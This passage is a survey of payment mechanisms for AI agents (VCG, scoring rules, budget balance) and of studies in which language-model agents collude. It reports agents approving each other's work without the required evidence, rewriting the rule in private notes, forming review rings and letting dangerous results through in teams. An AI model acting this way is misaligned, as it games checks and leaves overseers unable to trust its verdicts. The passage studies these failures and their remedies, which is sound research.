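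The payments can also drive agents away. Suppose a customer may order a research report from an agent service. The report is worth b to the customer and costs the service s to produce. Each side knows only its own number, and both numbers are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The service should produce the report whenever b is greater than s. The formula makes the customer pay

$$\frac{1+b^2-s^2}{2}$$

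whether or not it gets a report. A customer with b = 0.5 gets a report half the time, which is worth 0.25 on average, but expects to pay 0.46. Only customers with b above about 0.82 expect to gain.

### What voluntary trade rules out

The service in this example always expects to gain at least 1/6, so it could give the customer a fixed rebate of 1/6. But a customer with b = 0 expects to lose 1/3, so it would still be 1/6 short. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no other payments can close the gap. If the two sides' values are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges, no mechanism can satisfy all of these conditions:

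- The trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller.
- Honesty is at least a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.
- Neither side expects to lose, whatever its own value.
- Nobody outside the trade adds money.

In the example, the smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6, which equals the average benefit from efficient trade. Without a subsidy, the best mechanism produces a report only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. That mechanism still achieves 84% of the possible benefit.

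The impossibility also depends on the continuous ranges. If the service's cost is either 1 or 4 and the customer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 satisfies every condition. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, note that a price set from outside also avoids the impossibility for a single item, if efficiency is judged only over trades that both sides accept at that price. They show that the impossibility returns with several units or several kinds of goods.

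VCG satisfies the other three conditions here by running a deficit. If b is 0.8 and s is 0.3, the customer pays 0.3 and the service receives 0.8, so somebody has to add 0.5. Bergemann and colleagues explain in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* that VCG tends to produce a deficit when agents need each other and a surplus when they compete.

### Why forecasting escapes

An organiser who will learn the outcome can pay each forecaster its proper score minus the average of the others' scores:

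$$\pi_i=s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j.$$

Suppose three agents give an event probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.36. Each agent receives its own score minus the average of the other two, so the first receives 0.96 − 0.555 = 0.405, the second 0.75 − 0.66 = 0.09, and the third 0.36 − 0.855 = −0.495. These payments sum to zero, as they would for any other forecasts or outcome.

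Honesty is still a dominant strategy, for the same reason as in WALLA. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) describes an equivalent rule that Kilgour and Gerchak published in 2004. That rule subtracts the average of all the scores, including the agent's own, which multiplies every payment here by two thirds.

The impossibility result for Groves mechanisms doesn't apply because each score depends only on one agent's forecast and the outcome. The organiser can therefore charge that score to the other agents without changing anyone's incentives. Under VCG, a report can change the chosen option and with it everyone else's gain, so the total payment doesn't split into parts that each depend on one agent's report. Like any proper scoring rule, this one guarantees honesty only if forecasters have no stake in the resulting decision.

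Because the payments balance, weaker agents lose. An agent that trusts its own forecast doesn't expect to lose. The one that reports 50% expects to score 0.75 and expects its rivals to average 0.66. But agents can learn from their results, and one that regularly loses will probably leave. If the third agent in the example leaves, the second becomes the weakest and receives 0.75 − 0.96 = −0.21. If the second also leaves, no agent remains to pay the best forecaster.

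Whoever wants the forecast can prevent this by contributing money. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) adds a client's payment to the agents' wagers and divides it according to their wagers and scores. Paying every participant the same fee would be simpler and wouldn't affect the incentive to be honest.

Hanson's *market scoring rule*, which Chun and Shachter also describe, makes the subsidy depend on how much the forecast improves. Agents report in turn, and each receives its own score minus the score of the forecast before it. An agent with nothing to add can repeat the previous forecast and receive zero, so no agent has to expect a loss. Suppose the organiser uses Brier scores and starts at 50%, and three agents then report 20%, 50% and 80%. If the event happens, they receive −0.39, 0.39 and 0.21. The organiser pays 0.21 in total, which is the last score minus the starting score. With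 Brier scores, this total cannot exceed 1 point, however many agents take part.

### Which limits bind

The table shows who funds each mechanism and which agents have a reason to stay away.

| Mechanism | Who funds it | Who may stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Proper score for each agent | Organiser | Agents whose costs exceed their score |
| Score minus the others' average | Other agents | Weaker forecasters |
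| WALLA | Other agents, plus a limited amount from the organiser | Agents with no advantage, which bet nothing |
| VCG among competing agents | Agents, who pay in a surplus | Agents that some options would harm |
| VCG among agents that need each other | Organiser, who covers a deficit | Usually nobody |
| d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments | Other agents | Agents that gain little from the decision |
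| Compensated scoring | Organiser | Experts who profit more by staying silent |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | Organiser, who also pays for audits | Agents whose benefit from selection the organiser badly overestimates |
| Peer prediction | Organiser | Agents whose effort costs more than they earn |
| Competitive debate | Losing debater | Weaker debaters |

### When the payment is a training reward

A developer can create training rewards without spending money, so a deficit doesn't matter. Balancing the payments also brings little benefit. Subtracting the other agents' average usually leaves the direction of training unchanged, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Training methods such as GRPO already subtract an average in a similar way. If the payments are balanced, the developer has to train each agent on its own payment, because the payments always sum to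 zero and agents trained on the sum would learn nothing.

A model can't quit its training, but it may learn to do the equivalent by declining to answer. If declining earns zero and forecasting earns −0.495 on average, training will favour declining. This may be useful if the model has nothing to contribute, but it also removes weaker agents that have information the others lack. A fixed bonus for answering can keep these agents participating.

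The rewards are free, but their size still matters. Multiplying them all by ten also multiplies the noise by ten, so a small penalty for lying is no easier to detect. If the model is also trained on other rewards, the relative sizes determine what it learns to prioritize. Too large a weight on truthful reports can teach it to give up on hard questions, as can too large a weight on the Brier term in confidence training.

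Checking answers also takes money or computation. A developer can hand out a million points for free but still has to pay people to check 50,000 essays. The extra training runs needed to calculate exact VCG charges also use computation.

Points on a public leaderboard have mostly relative value, since giving every agent an extra point doesn't change the ranking. If the ranking decides who wins a fixed cash prize, the organiser knows the cost in advance, but agents may exaggerate their forecasts to finish first.

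### One owner or rival companies

A company that owns all the agents can require them to take part. Bergemann and colleagues point out that internal planning can therefore achieve efficient decisions, honest reporting and a balanced budget together. Any surplus also stays within the company, so refunding it matters less.

A company that rents models from several providers can make the models answer, but if it pays a fixed price per query, the models' scores don't affect what the providers earn. The providers have a financial reason to care about the scores only if the company uses them to decide whose model to rent next.

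When rival companies run their own agents, it matters who pays and whether each company is willing to take part. In Bergemann and colleagues' supply-chain example, a retailer both runs the mechanism and participates in it. After covering the deficit, the retailer is no better off under VCG than without cooperation, and the supplier gets the entire gain. The retailer could keep some of the gain by charging the supplier a flat fee. If a joint plan creates a gain of 10 and the fee is 4, the supplier keeps 6. But if the gain is only 3, the supplier will refuse, and both sides lose the benefit of the plan. The retailer doesn't know the gain in advance, so Bergemann and colleagues suggest trying different fees over time.

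## What can a colluding group do to these payments?

The guarantees for scoring rules and VCG apply to agents that each decide alone. A group can often do better by lying together, even when no member could gain by lying alone. *Collusion* means any joint departure from the intended behaviour that benefits the agents involved, whether or not they agreed on it.

### Two agents that want the same option

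In the earlier VCG example, agent 1 values option A at 6, agent 2 values option B at 5, and agent 3 values A at 2. If all three report honestly, A wins and agent 1 pays 3. Suppose instead that agents 1 and 3 each report 10 for A. A then wins 20 to 5, and would still win 10 to 5 if either one were removed, so neither pays.

Here the lie costs only the organiser, but it can also lead to a worse decision. If agent 2 valued B at 9, B should win by 9 to 8. With the two false reports, A wins by 20 to 9, and again nobody pays. Neither liar would gain by reporting its true value while the other kept lying, because it would get A for free either way.

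The plan can leave agent 3 worse off if the pair misjudges agent 2. If agent 2 reports 15, A still wins, but agents 1 and 3 now pay 5 each, and agent 3 values A at only 2. *Prooφ* (2024), a design for a market in cryptographic proofs, uses this kind of risk to deter collusion. A buyer and a seller in that market can be sure of profiting from collusion only if they know the other bids, so the market hides those bids.

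Green and Laffont (1979) studied the choice of whether to go ahead with a project that each agent may value at any positive or negative amount. They proved that no other payments prevent collusion if the mechanism must always make the best decision and honesty must be a dominant strategy for each agent. Some group can still gain by lying together, even if only groups of one particular size, such as five, can form.

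The reason resembles the obstacle to budget balance in the previous section. Suppose everyone except a pair of agents is indifferent to the project. For honesty to be the pair's best strategy, the pair's total payment must be the same whatever the two agents report. Otherwise they could sometimes gain by choosing the reports with the larger total. Only Groves payments make honesty dominant for each agent, and they can't keep the pair's total constant for the same reason that they can't keep it at zero.

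An organiser that knows who is working together can treat each group as one agent. In the example, agents 1 and 3 become a single agent that values A at 8. It pays 5, the value that agent 2 loses, and it can't reduce that charge by lying. But the two would pay only 3 in total as separate honest agents, so they have a reason to hide their connection.

Green and Laffont show that a given group's expected gain from lying shrinks towards zero as more agents take part. If agents' values are independent and normally distributed, it also becomes very unlikely that any group much smaller than the square root of the population (well under 100 agents out of 10,000) could gain noticeably per member. But a developer could easily run more than 100 copies of a model, and the copies' values wouldn't be independent.

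### Averaging away a disagreement

Forecasters can collude without any of this risk. Chun and Shachter consider two agents, one who thinks an event is 20% likely and one who thinks it is 80% likely. If both report honestly, one gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the other 0.96, a total of 1.32 whether or not the event happens. If both report 50%, each gets 0.75, so the pair gains 0.18 points without knowing anything more about the event.

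In general, a group with beliefs pᵢ and an average belief p̄ gains

$$\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

by reporting the average. Agents that believe 40% and 60% would gain only 0.02, a ninth as much. Chun and Shachter prove that every strictly proper score for yes-or-no events allows such a guaranteed profit whenever the members disagree, though the best shared report isn't always the ordinary average.

Each of the two agents expects 0.84 points from an honest report and only 0.75 from reporting 50%, so neither would agree to report 50% without a side payment. They can agree that the agent that believed 20% pays the other 0.30 points if the event happens and receives 0.30 points if it doesn't. Each then expects 0.09 points more than if both had been honest. A developer that owns both agents doesn't need this arrangement, because it collects both scores.

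An intermediary can also take the profit. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, submits their average under every forecaster's name, and pays each forecaster as if it had submitted their original forecast. The forecasters might never find out. A service that resells several companies' models could do the same.

The aggregator no longer sees the agents' disagreement, which may be the most useful part of their reports. Two forecasts of 50% look like a consensus, while forecasts of 20% and 80% suggest that one agent knows something the other doesn't. The aggregator also can't tell which agent is more accurate or give it more weight. If the aggregator only wanted the simple average, it would lose nothing when the pair reports exactly 50%. But *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* points out that many other false reports are profitable too. Here,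 any shared report between about 42% and 58% guarantees the pair a gain.

Payments that sum to zero protect the organiser's money from a colluding group, but the group can still gain at the other agents' expense. In the previous section's example, agents that reported 80%, 50% and 20% received 0.405, 0.09 and −0.495 when the event happened. If the first and third agents instead agree to report 50%, all three receive zero. The pair's total rises from −0.09 to 0, and the honest second agent no longer earns 0.09.

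If all three agents collude, their payments still sum to zero, so they can't increase their total. Chun and Shachter show that a group can profit under this kind of rule only if it leaves out at least one agent. When many similar agents take part, the most profitable group contains half of them, because it has many differing reports to average and many outsiders to fund its gain.

### Payments that resist averaging

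Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, designed a payment that removes the guaranteed profit as long as every report lies between ε and 1 − ε. If n agents' reports add up to R, agent i receives

$$\pi_i=\Big(R-\frac n2\Big)^k+k\,(y-r_i)\Big(R-\frac n2\Big)^{k-1},$$

where k is an even number and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Honesty is still each agent's best strategy. A group's total payment depends only on the sum of its reports, so moving two forecasts towards each other changes nothing. Raising the sum earns the group more if the event happens but less if it doesn't, so that isn't a sure profit either.

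The proof requires k to be larger than (n + 2)/(2ε). With five agents and reports between 10% and 90%, k must be at least 36, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach 10¹³. The organiser can scale down all payments, but then agents earn almost nothing for accuracy in ordinary cases. Even before scaling, no agent wins or loses as much as a billionth of a point if the five reports average 60%.

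Freeman and colleagues also have a design with moderate payments that works for all reports. Part of each agent's payment is the score of the median report, which leaves a group little to manipulate. But an agent often earns no more by being honest than by lying. With reports of 20%, 50% and 80%, the third agent could report 95% instead and receive the same payment.

*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* removes the limits on reports while keeping honesty strictly best for each agent. Apart from a correction for extreme cases, agent i receives

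$$\pi_i=s(r_i)-(n-1)^2\,s(\bar r_{-i}),$$

where s is the Brier score and r̄₋ᵢ is the average of the other agents' reports. As before, a group's total depends only on the sum of its reports.

However, the second term gives each agent a strong interest in the others being wrong. Suppose three agents are certain that an event will happen. If they all report 100% and it happens, each receives 1 − 4 = −3. If they all report 0% instead, each receives 0. The gain isn't guaranteed, because lying would lose them 3 points each if the event didn't happen, but they are certain it will. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis that gives a more general form of this example, leaves open whether any payment can make honesty strictly best for each agent and also stop groups from gaining in expectation.

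Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to solve this by pairing agents at random and paying each agent its score minus its partner's. The proof covers only each agent's own reward, not side payments between agents. The agents that believe 20% and 80% can still raise their total by 0.18 by both reporting 50% if they land in different pairs, and they lose nothing if they land in the same pair, so lying is worth trying.

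### One owner, several names

A colluding group may be a single participant using several names. Suppose one agent values A at 8 and a rival values B at 5. Under VCG, the agent pays 5 for A. If it registers under two names and reports a value of 10 for A under each, it pays nothing.

The computer scientist Makoto Yokoo and colleagues studied such *false-name bids* in internet auctions. They proved that no auction for bundles of goods can both always be efficient and make honest bidding under one name a dominant strategy. A second-price auction for a single item is safe, because an extra bid can only raise the price.

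False names also affect betting mechanisms such as WALLA, which charges each agent in proportion to the square of its wager, so splitting a wager between two names reduces the total charge. In the earlier example with c = 0.5, an agent that expects to beat the others by 0.2 points gains 0.020 on average under one name. If the others bet 1 in total, it can enter WALLA I twice, bet about 0.15 under each name, and expect to gain 0.030. Its total wager rises by half, which also increases its influence on the forecast. In a plain majority vote, an agent with ten names gets ten votes.

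A developer can create another agent by running the same model again, whereas a person who wants a second identity may need another bank account or set of documents. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that developers can copy, modify or restart agents at almost no cost. If a platform bans "Model A", its developer might return with a slightly altered "Model A.1" and a clean reputation. The platform could instead verify who owns each agent and treat all of one owner's agents as a single participant, which is Green and Laffont's remedy for known groups.

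### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model can act together even if they have different owners and never communicate. Given similar prompts, they are likely to reason in similar ways and submit similar reports.

Under VCG, this similarity is useful to a colluding group. In Green and Laffont's model, the members of a group do best by all reporting the same amount, whatever total they want to report. They expected unspoken collusion to be difficult because the best lie depends on how many others join in, but a copy that knows how many copies are taking part wouldn't have to guess that number.

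The definition of a dominant strategy also doesn't account for copies of a model that expect each other to make the same choice. It compares an agent's possible reports while holding the other reports fixed, but such a copy might instead compare everyone being honest with everyone lying. It's unclear whether current models reason this way about payments.

Training could produce joint lies without any such reasoning. Suppose one network plays both agent 1 and agent 3 in the VCG example, and the developer trains it on their combined payoff. If agent 3 reports 10 while agent 1 stays honest, agent 1's charge falls from 3 to zero, so training rewards agent 3's lie. If the developer instead credits each copy only with its own payoff, agent 3 gains nothing by lying, so training doesn't favour the lie. Separating the payoffs is a simple precaution, but copies can still converge on a shared shortcut,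 as the section on peer prediction explained.

Shared weights can make collusion less profitable in forecasting. Copies that see the same evidence and hold the same belief can't gain by averaging their reports, so under an ordinary Brier score they do best by reporting honestly. Under the anti-averaging payment with the (n − 1)² term, however, they can gain by lying together. For example, three identical agents that are certain of an event would each gain 3 points if they all denied it.

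### Leaving the group nothing to gain

If every agent is in the group, payments that sum to zero can protect the decision as well as the organiser's money. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments sum to zero, so the group's total payoff equals the total value of the chosen option. The mechanism picks the best option when all agents are honest, so lying can't raise that total. This proof covers only a group that includes everyone, and a smaller group may still gain at the others' expense.

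In 2006, the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim proved more broadly that, in many settings, an organiser can do as well when agents collude as when they don't. In the simplest case, the organiser sets the payments so that its own payoff is the same whatever the agents report. The agents can then shift gains and losses among themselves, but they can't reduce the organiser's payoff.

Che and Kim's result is consistent with Green and Laffont's because it doesn't require honesty to be a dominant strategy. Che and Kim also assume that agents are risk-neutral and collude only on what to report, not on whether to take part. If only some agents collude, the organiser needs stronger protection for the honest ones. Applying the result to language models would require the organiser to value every decision in the same units as the payments, which is easier for a sale than for an answer to a research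 question.

### Paying agents to report each other

Competition authorities often turn cartel members against one another. Idowu and colleagues cite a European truck cartel in which the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the scheme. They suggest that AI platforms could likewise spare the first agent to report a collusive plan and give smaller benefits to agents that report later. This proposal relies on an analogy with companies, but a software agent can change its identity more easily than a company can.

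*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme for robots controlled by language models. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. If agents plan to collude, the first to report the plan before it causes damage receives the others' deposits. The reporting agent must pay a second deposit, which it loses if the report proves false. Cryptography hides its identity from the others.

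Reporting has to pay more than colluding. In the worst case, two agents plan to take all M tasks in the system, with a profit of u on each. Each would earn Mu/2, so the deposit D must satisfy

$$D\ge\frac{Mu}{2}.$$

Liu and colleagues present this as a proof that rational agents will report a conspiracy, but a reward that large also gives an agent a reason to start one just to report it.

In one simulation, ten agents competed for 1,000 tasks that paid 100 points each. Without a defence, two colluding agents that blocked the others' access cut the share of completed tasks from 70.5% to 62.3%. When one agent reported the plan, the share returned to 70.5%. The simulation included a reporting agent by design, so the result shows the effect of a report but not whether an agent would make one.

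In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 chose whether to collude. All of them colluded when there was no deposit. With a deposit of 1,000 points, Gemini stopped, but DeepSeek's collusion rate was still 63%, and it rose to 85% when reports weren't anonymous. With a deposit of 500 points, GPT's collusion rate was 53% if there was a reward for reporting and 67% if there wasn't.

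Liu and colleagues recommend a deposit of at least 2,000 points. With 1,000 tasks, a 2,000-point deposit meets their bound only if agents keep no more than 4 of the 100 points they earn per task. The bound covers the worst case, so a deposit below the bound may be enough in practice, but the evidence for that comes from how these models behave rather than from the proof.

The scheme also assumes that every agent is independent and self-interested. If one company owns both colluders, a reward for reporting collusion only moves money between that company's accounts. The platform must also verify each report by watching whether the accused agents carry out the plan. That may work for a robot that blocks a doorway, but two forecasters that agree to say 50% look the same as two that honestly believe it. If copies of a model make the same choice without communicating, there is no plan to report.

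## Do language model agents collude when they judge each other's work?

Agents that work together repeatedly and earn points for their verdicts can learn from those points to approve each other's work without checking it, even if nobody planned this. But models can judge their peers well. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), the scores that twelve agents gave each other closely tracked the agents' accuracy on two benchmarks.

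### A reward for breaking the rule

Shi, Zhang and Yang designed a game to study whether agents collude in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each, both agents do their own task, such as finding out whether a short program has a bug, while a log records every tool they use. They then exchange messages, and each approves or rejects the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may approve only after receiving the other's complete log. But a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and an agent can send only about 1,000 per episode, so the rules always require both agents to reject.

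The reward conflicts with the rule because both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth, whether or not the log arrived. After each episode, they learn which verdicts were right and write private notes, and they remember all earlier episodes. They are prompted to maximize their reward while complying with the rule.

An episode counts as collusive if both agents approve without the log. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, report that Shi, Zhang and Yang saw this in 93.6% of runs across ten models. They trace it to the payoffs. If the other agent's work is right with probability p, the expected rewards from a verdict are

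$$\text{approve: }10p,\qquad \text{reject: }10(1-p).$$

Approving therefore has a higher expected score whenever p is above 50%. The agents in the experiments got about 87% of tasks right, so approving earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. An agent that followed the rule kept learning that its verdict had been wrong. The incentive to break the rule grows as agents become more competent.

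The problem is that each verdict is used in two ways. The agent is rewarded for it as a forecast of whether the work is right, and "approve" is the honest forecast for work that is 87% likely to be right. But the rule also counts the verdict as confirmation that the agent has seen the log.

A penalty for approving wrong work is a poor solution. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and approving wrong work costs a further λ points. Approving without the log still pays more if

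$$\lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

At p = 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 11, or about 57 points on the game's scale. At p = 0.99, it must exceed 196 because the agent incurs it so rarely.

The penalty can be much smaller if it applies to every approval made without the log. In the game, any penalty above 20p − 10 points is enough. That threshold is 7.4 points at p = 0.87 and never more than 10. The designer has to know whether the log arrived, but not whether the work was right.

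### How the rule gives way

The payoffs explain why agents might approve each other's work, but some models collude far more often than others. On ten task sequences, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%, although Gemma's work was slightly more accurate.

Agents usually reinterpret the rule in their private notes before they break it. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing." Before first approving without the log, 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6 and all 100 running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a note of this kind. When a Claude agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it approved in the next episode 97.2% of the time. After other notes, it never did. The notes might cause the change or only reflect it.

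### Collusion without a reward

If the reward were the only reason agents broke the rule, they should follow it again once the reward is removed. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this on code-checking tasks with 45 pairs of agents, 15 from each of three models. Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second joint approval, then resumed it several times with a different change each time. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents approved without the log. Before deleting any memories, Cahyono stopped the reward without telling the agents.

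| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, explained | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
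| All memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour but not to maintain it. Simple deference is also an unlikely explanation, because if it alone explained the approvals, some of the unrewarded pairs should have colluded too. Deference does occur elsewhere, though. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) found that models acting as auditors revised their estimates when colleagues objected without offering new evidence.

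The penalty results are weaker evidence against incentives than they seem. A 10-point penalty for approving without the log makes rejecting the better choice whenever p is below 1. At p = 0.87, approving loses 1.3 points on average, while rejecting gains 1.3. But the agents had only four episodes to discover this, and in the unexplained version they saw only a lower reward. When a message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna mostly stopped colluding. The other two models mostly continued, even though the message had told them the reason for the penalty.

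Memory seems to sustain collusion, but no single part of it is essential for all three models. Deleting the private notes made little difference, so collusion can continue without them, even if they help start it. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory. Pairs with full memory still colluded in 72% of episodes.

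Cahyono also cut histories off before the first joint approval, when agents had mostly rejected, and changed the rule to allow approval based on a summary. Nearly all of these agents approved immediately, so they weren't just repeating their earlier decisions.

### Replacing a partner or repairing the channel

An operator who catches two agents approving work they haven't seen might replace one of them. Cahyono simulated this by erasing one agent's memory. With the reward stopped, the replacement always rejected, but its experienced partner still often approved without seeing the log. It did so in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

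While the reward remained in place, the newcomer often learned to approve as well. Within five episodes, 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna pairs had approved each other's work at least twice, compared with 2 of 15 pairs in which both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, even when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 pairs in which the newcomer was a different model.

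The most successful change made the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and planted faults in Bob's work. Alice approved the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. However, the experiment's settings list a "scripted" delivery, so a program probably sent Bob's log. If so, the test shows that colluding agents use a log when they receive one, but not that they would insist on one. Luo, Fu and colleagues found that untrained Qwen3.6 agents approved without the complete log in 47.5% of verdicts even when there was room to send it. In some of those cases, the log had arrived slightly altered, but a more lenient check still put the figure at 35.0%.

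Whether collusion persists may also depend on the task. When Cahyono repeated the experiment with database searches and five GPT-6-Luna pairs, telling the agents that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes. All the saved pairs had started colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

### Training agents to insist on evidence

PROVE, short for Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence, changes the model instead of the game. During training, the agents still see the original points and feedback, but a different reward adjusts the model's weights:

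| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work is right | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work is wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by 1 point no matter how reliable the other agent is. But an agent earns more by reading the log and judging correctly than by rejecting everything. A program checks whether the log arrived by comparing it with the text of the messages, so the reward doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

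The method also rewards the steps that lead to a verdict. A message gets the average reward of the two verdicts in that episode, and a private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. Each step in an agent's own task gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and -1 if it is wrong. Agents trained without this last reward became worse at their tasks. After four rounds of training, they solved 80.8%, compared with 86.7% for agents trained with it.

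Luo, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games, then tested it on ten new task sequences with ten episodes each. Collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, or one episode out of 100. Task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −5.2 to +4.0 points, so a moderate loss is still possible.

The trained agents kept to the rule even though the game still penalized them for it. When an untrained agent learned that a rejection had been wrong, it wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and 72% of such notes led to an approval without the log in the next episode. For trained agents, the figures were 32% and 9%. Training also worked with a reworded rule, with different message limits and with an untrained partner.

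The improvement in judging work is less clear. The share of wrong work that agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but most of the increase came from games where the log couldn't be sent and agents should reject everything. In games where the log could be sent, the reported totals imply that rejections of wrong work rose only from 8 of 26 cases to 13 of 28. The trained agents still approved work without the complete log in 33.0% of verdicts in these games, although many of the logs had arrived nearly complete or in a different format.

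Luo, Fu and colleagues also note that the trained model colludes less than all ten models in the original study, but the comparison favours their model because the others had no training in this game. They tested one model, in pairs, on one kind of rule, so agents that learned to wait for a log might not also wait for test results before approving code. The method also requires a rule that a program can check, which excludes requirements such as "approve only if the argument is convincing". Approving still earns more points in the game, so later training on those points could undo the effect.

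### Is it really collusion?

Joint approval without the log counts as collusion in the broad sense used so far, because both agents depart from the intended behaviour and both gain. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar definition, which requires that the agents jointly benefit at a victim's expense, but not that they act secretly or intentionally. Here the victim is whoever relies on the checks. In the untrained Qwen3.6 games where the log couldn't be sent, about one in seven approvals was for wrong work.

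Economists often define collusion more narrowly. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines it as a scheme in which firms reward each other for keeping prices high and punish any firm that doesn't. The punishment is needed because each firm could otherwise gain by undercutting the rest. Agents in the verification game have no such temptation, because an agent's own verdict earns 10p or 10(1 − p) whatever the other agent decides. An agent therefore benefits from approving even without a partner's cooperation.

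There is also little sign that agents punish partners who reject their work. When Luo, Fu and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that almost always rejected its work, the untrained agent still approved 69.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent. In Cahyono's experiment, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents approved less often after a newcomer replaced their partner. They may have been retaliating, or the newcomer's messages may have reminded them of the rule.

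Cahyono also tested whether GPT-6-Luna agents would lie for each other. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent answered "no". Agents with a history of colluding approved 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, then truthfully answered "no" all 60 times. This suggests asking separately whether the log arrived and how likely the work is to be right, so that an agent could answer both questions honestly. But the agents themselves lost nothing by answering "no" in this test, and their answers might change if they did.

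Most of these agents therefore seem to have learned separately to break the same rule, although 9 of Cahyono's 45 pairs began with an open agreement. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because the deposit scheme described earlier would usually have no conspiracy to expose, and an agent separated from its partner would still approve work it hasn't seen.

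Models will also collude in the stronger sense when an experiment gives them allies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated a scientific conference in which 50 agents submitted papers and reviewed each other's. They put ten agents in two rings of five, told ring members to maximize their ring's acceptances, and allowed reviewers to give allies top scores. Ring members did so in 83% to 100% of the cases where they could.

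Ring members also marked down outsiders' papers. With DeepSeek, they did this in 75% of cases, compared with 12% for reviewers outside the rings. This partly served their goal, since pushing out a rival's paper frees a place that an ally might get. But when the researchers told ring members to count only their own papers, they still marked down outsiders 39% of the time. A payoff calculation predicted no such difference, so belonging to a group apparently had an effect of its own. The researchers created the rings, so these results don't show how often models would form one themselves.

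### When checking is nobody's job

Agents can also let bad work through even when they aren't rewarded for it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but meeting both goals was impossible.

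The teams' programs usually missed more cases than a single agent's. The share they caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. No agent earned points for approving another's work, so the payoffs from the verification game can't explain the teams' worse results.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program. Teams tested the whole program less often than single agents, discovered fewer dangerous results, and were less likely to fix the ones they found. The gap averaged 24 percentage points across all the models, but shrank to 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, discovering and fixing problems, so these behaviours statistically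 account for 84% of the gap.

This is good evidence, but it does not prove causation. The model that labelled the behaviours from transcripts had access to each program's performance, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were Claude models.

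Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions focused on safety. The best remedy combined a document setting out the safety requirements with a safety lead, who was a programmer responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent, without any reward for checking.
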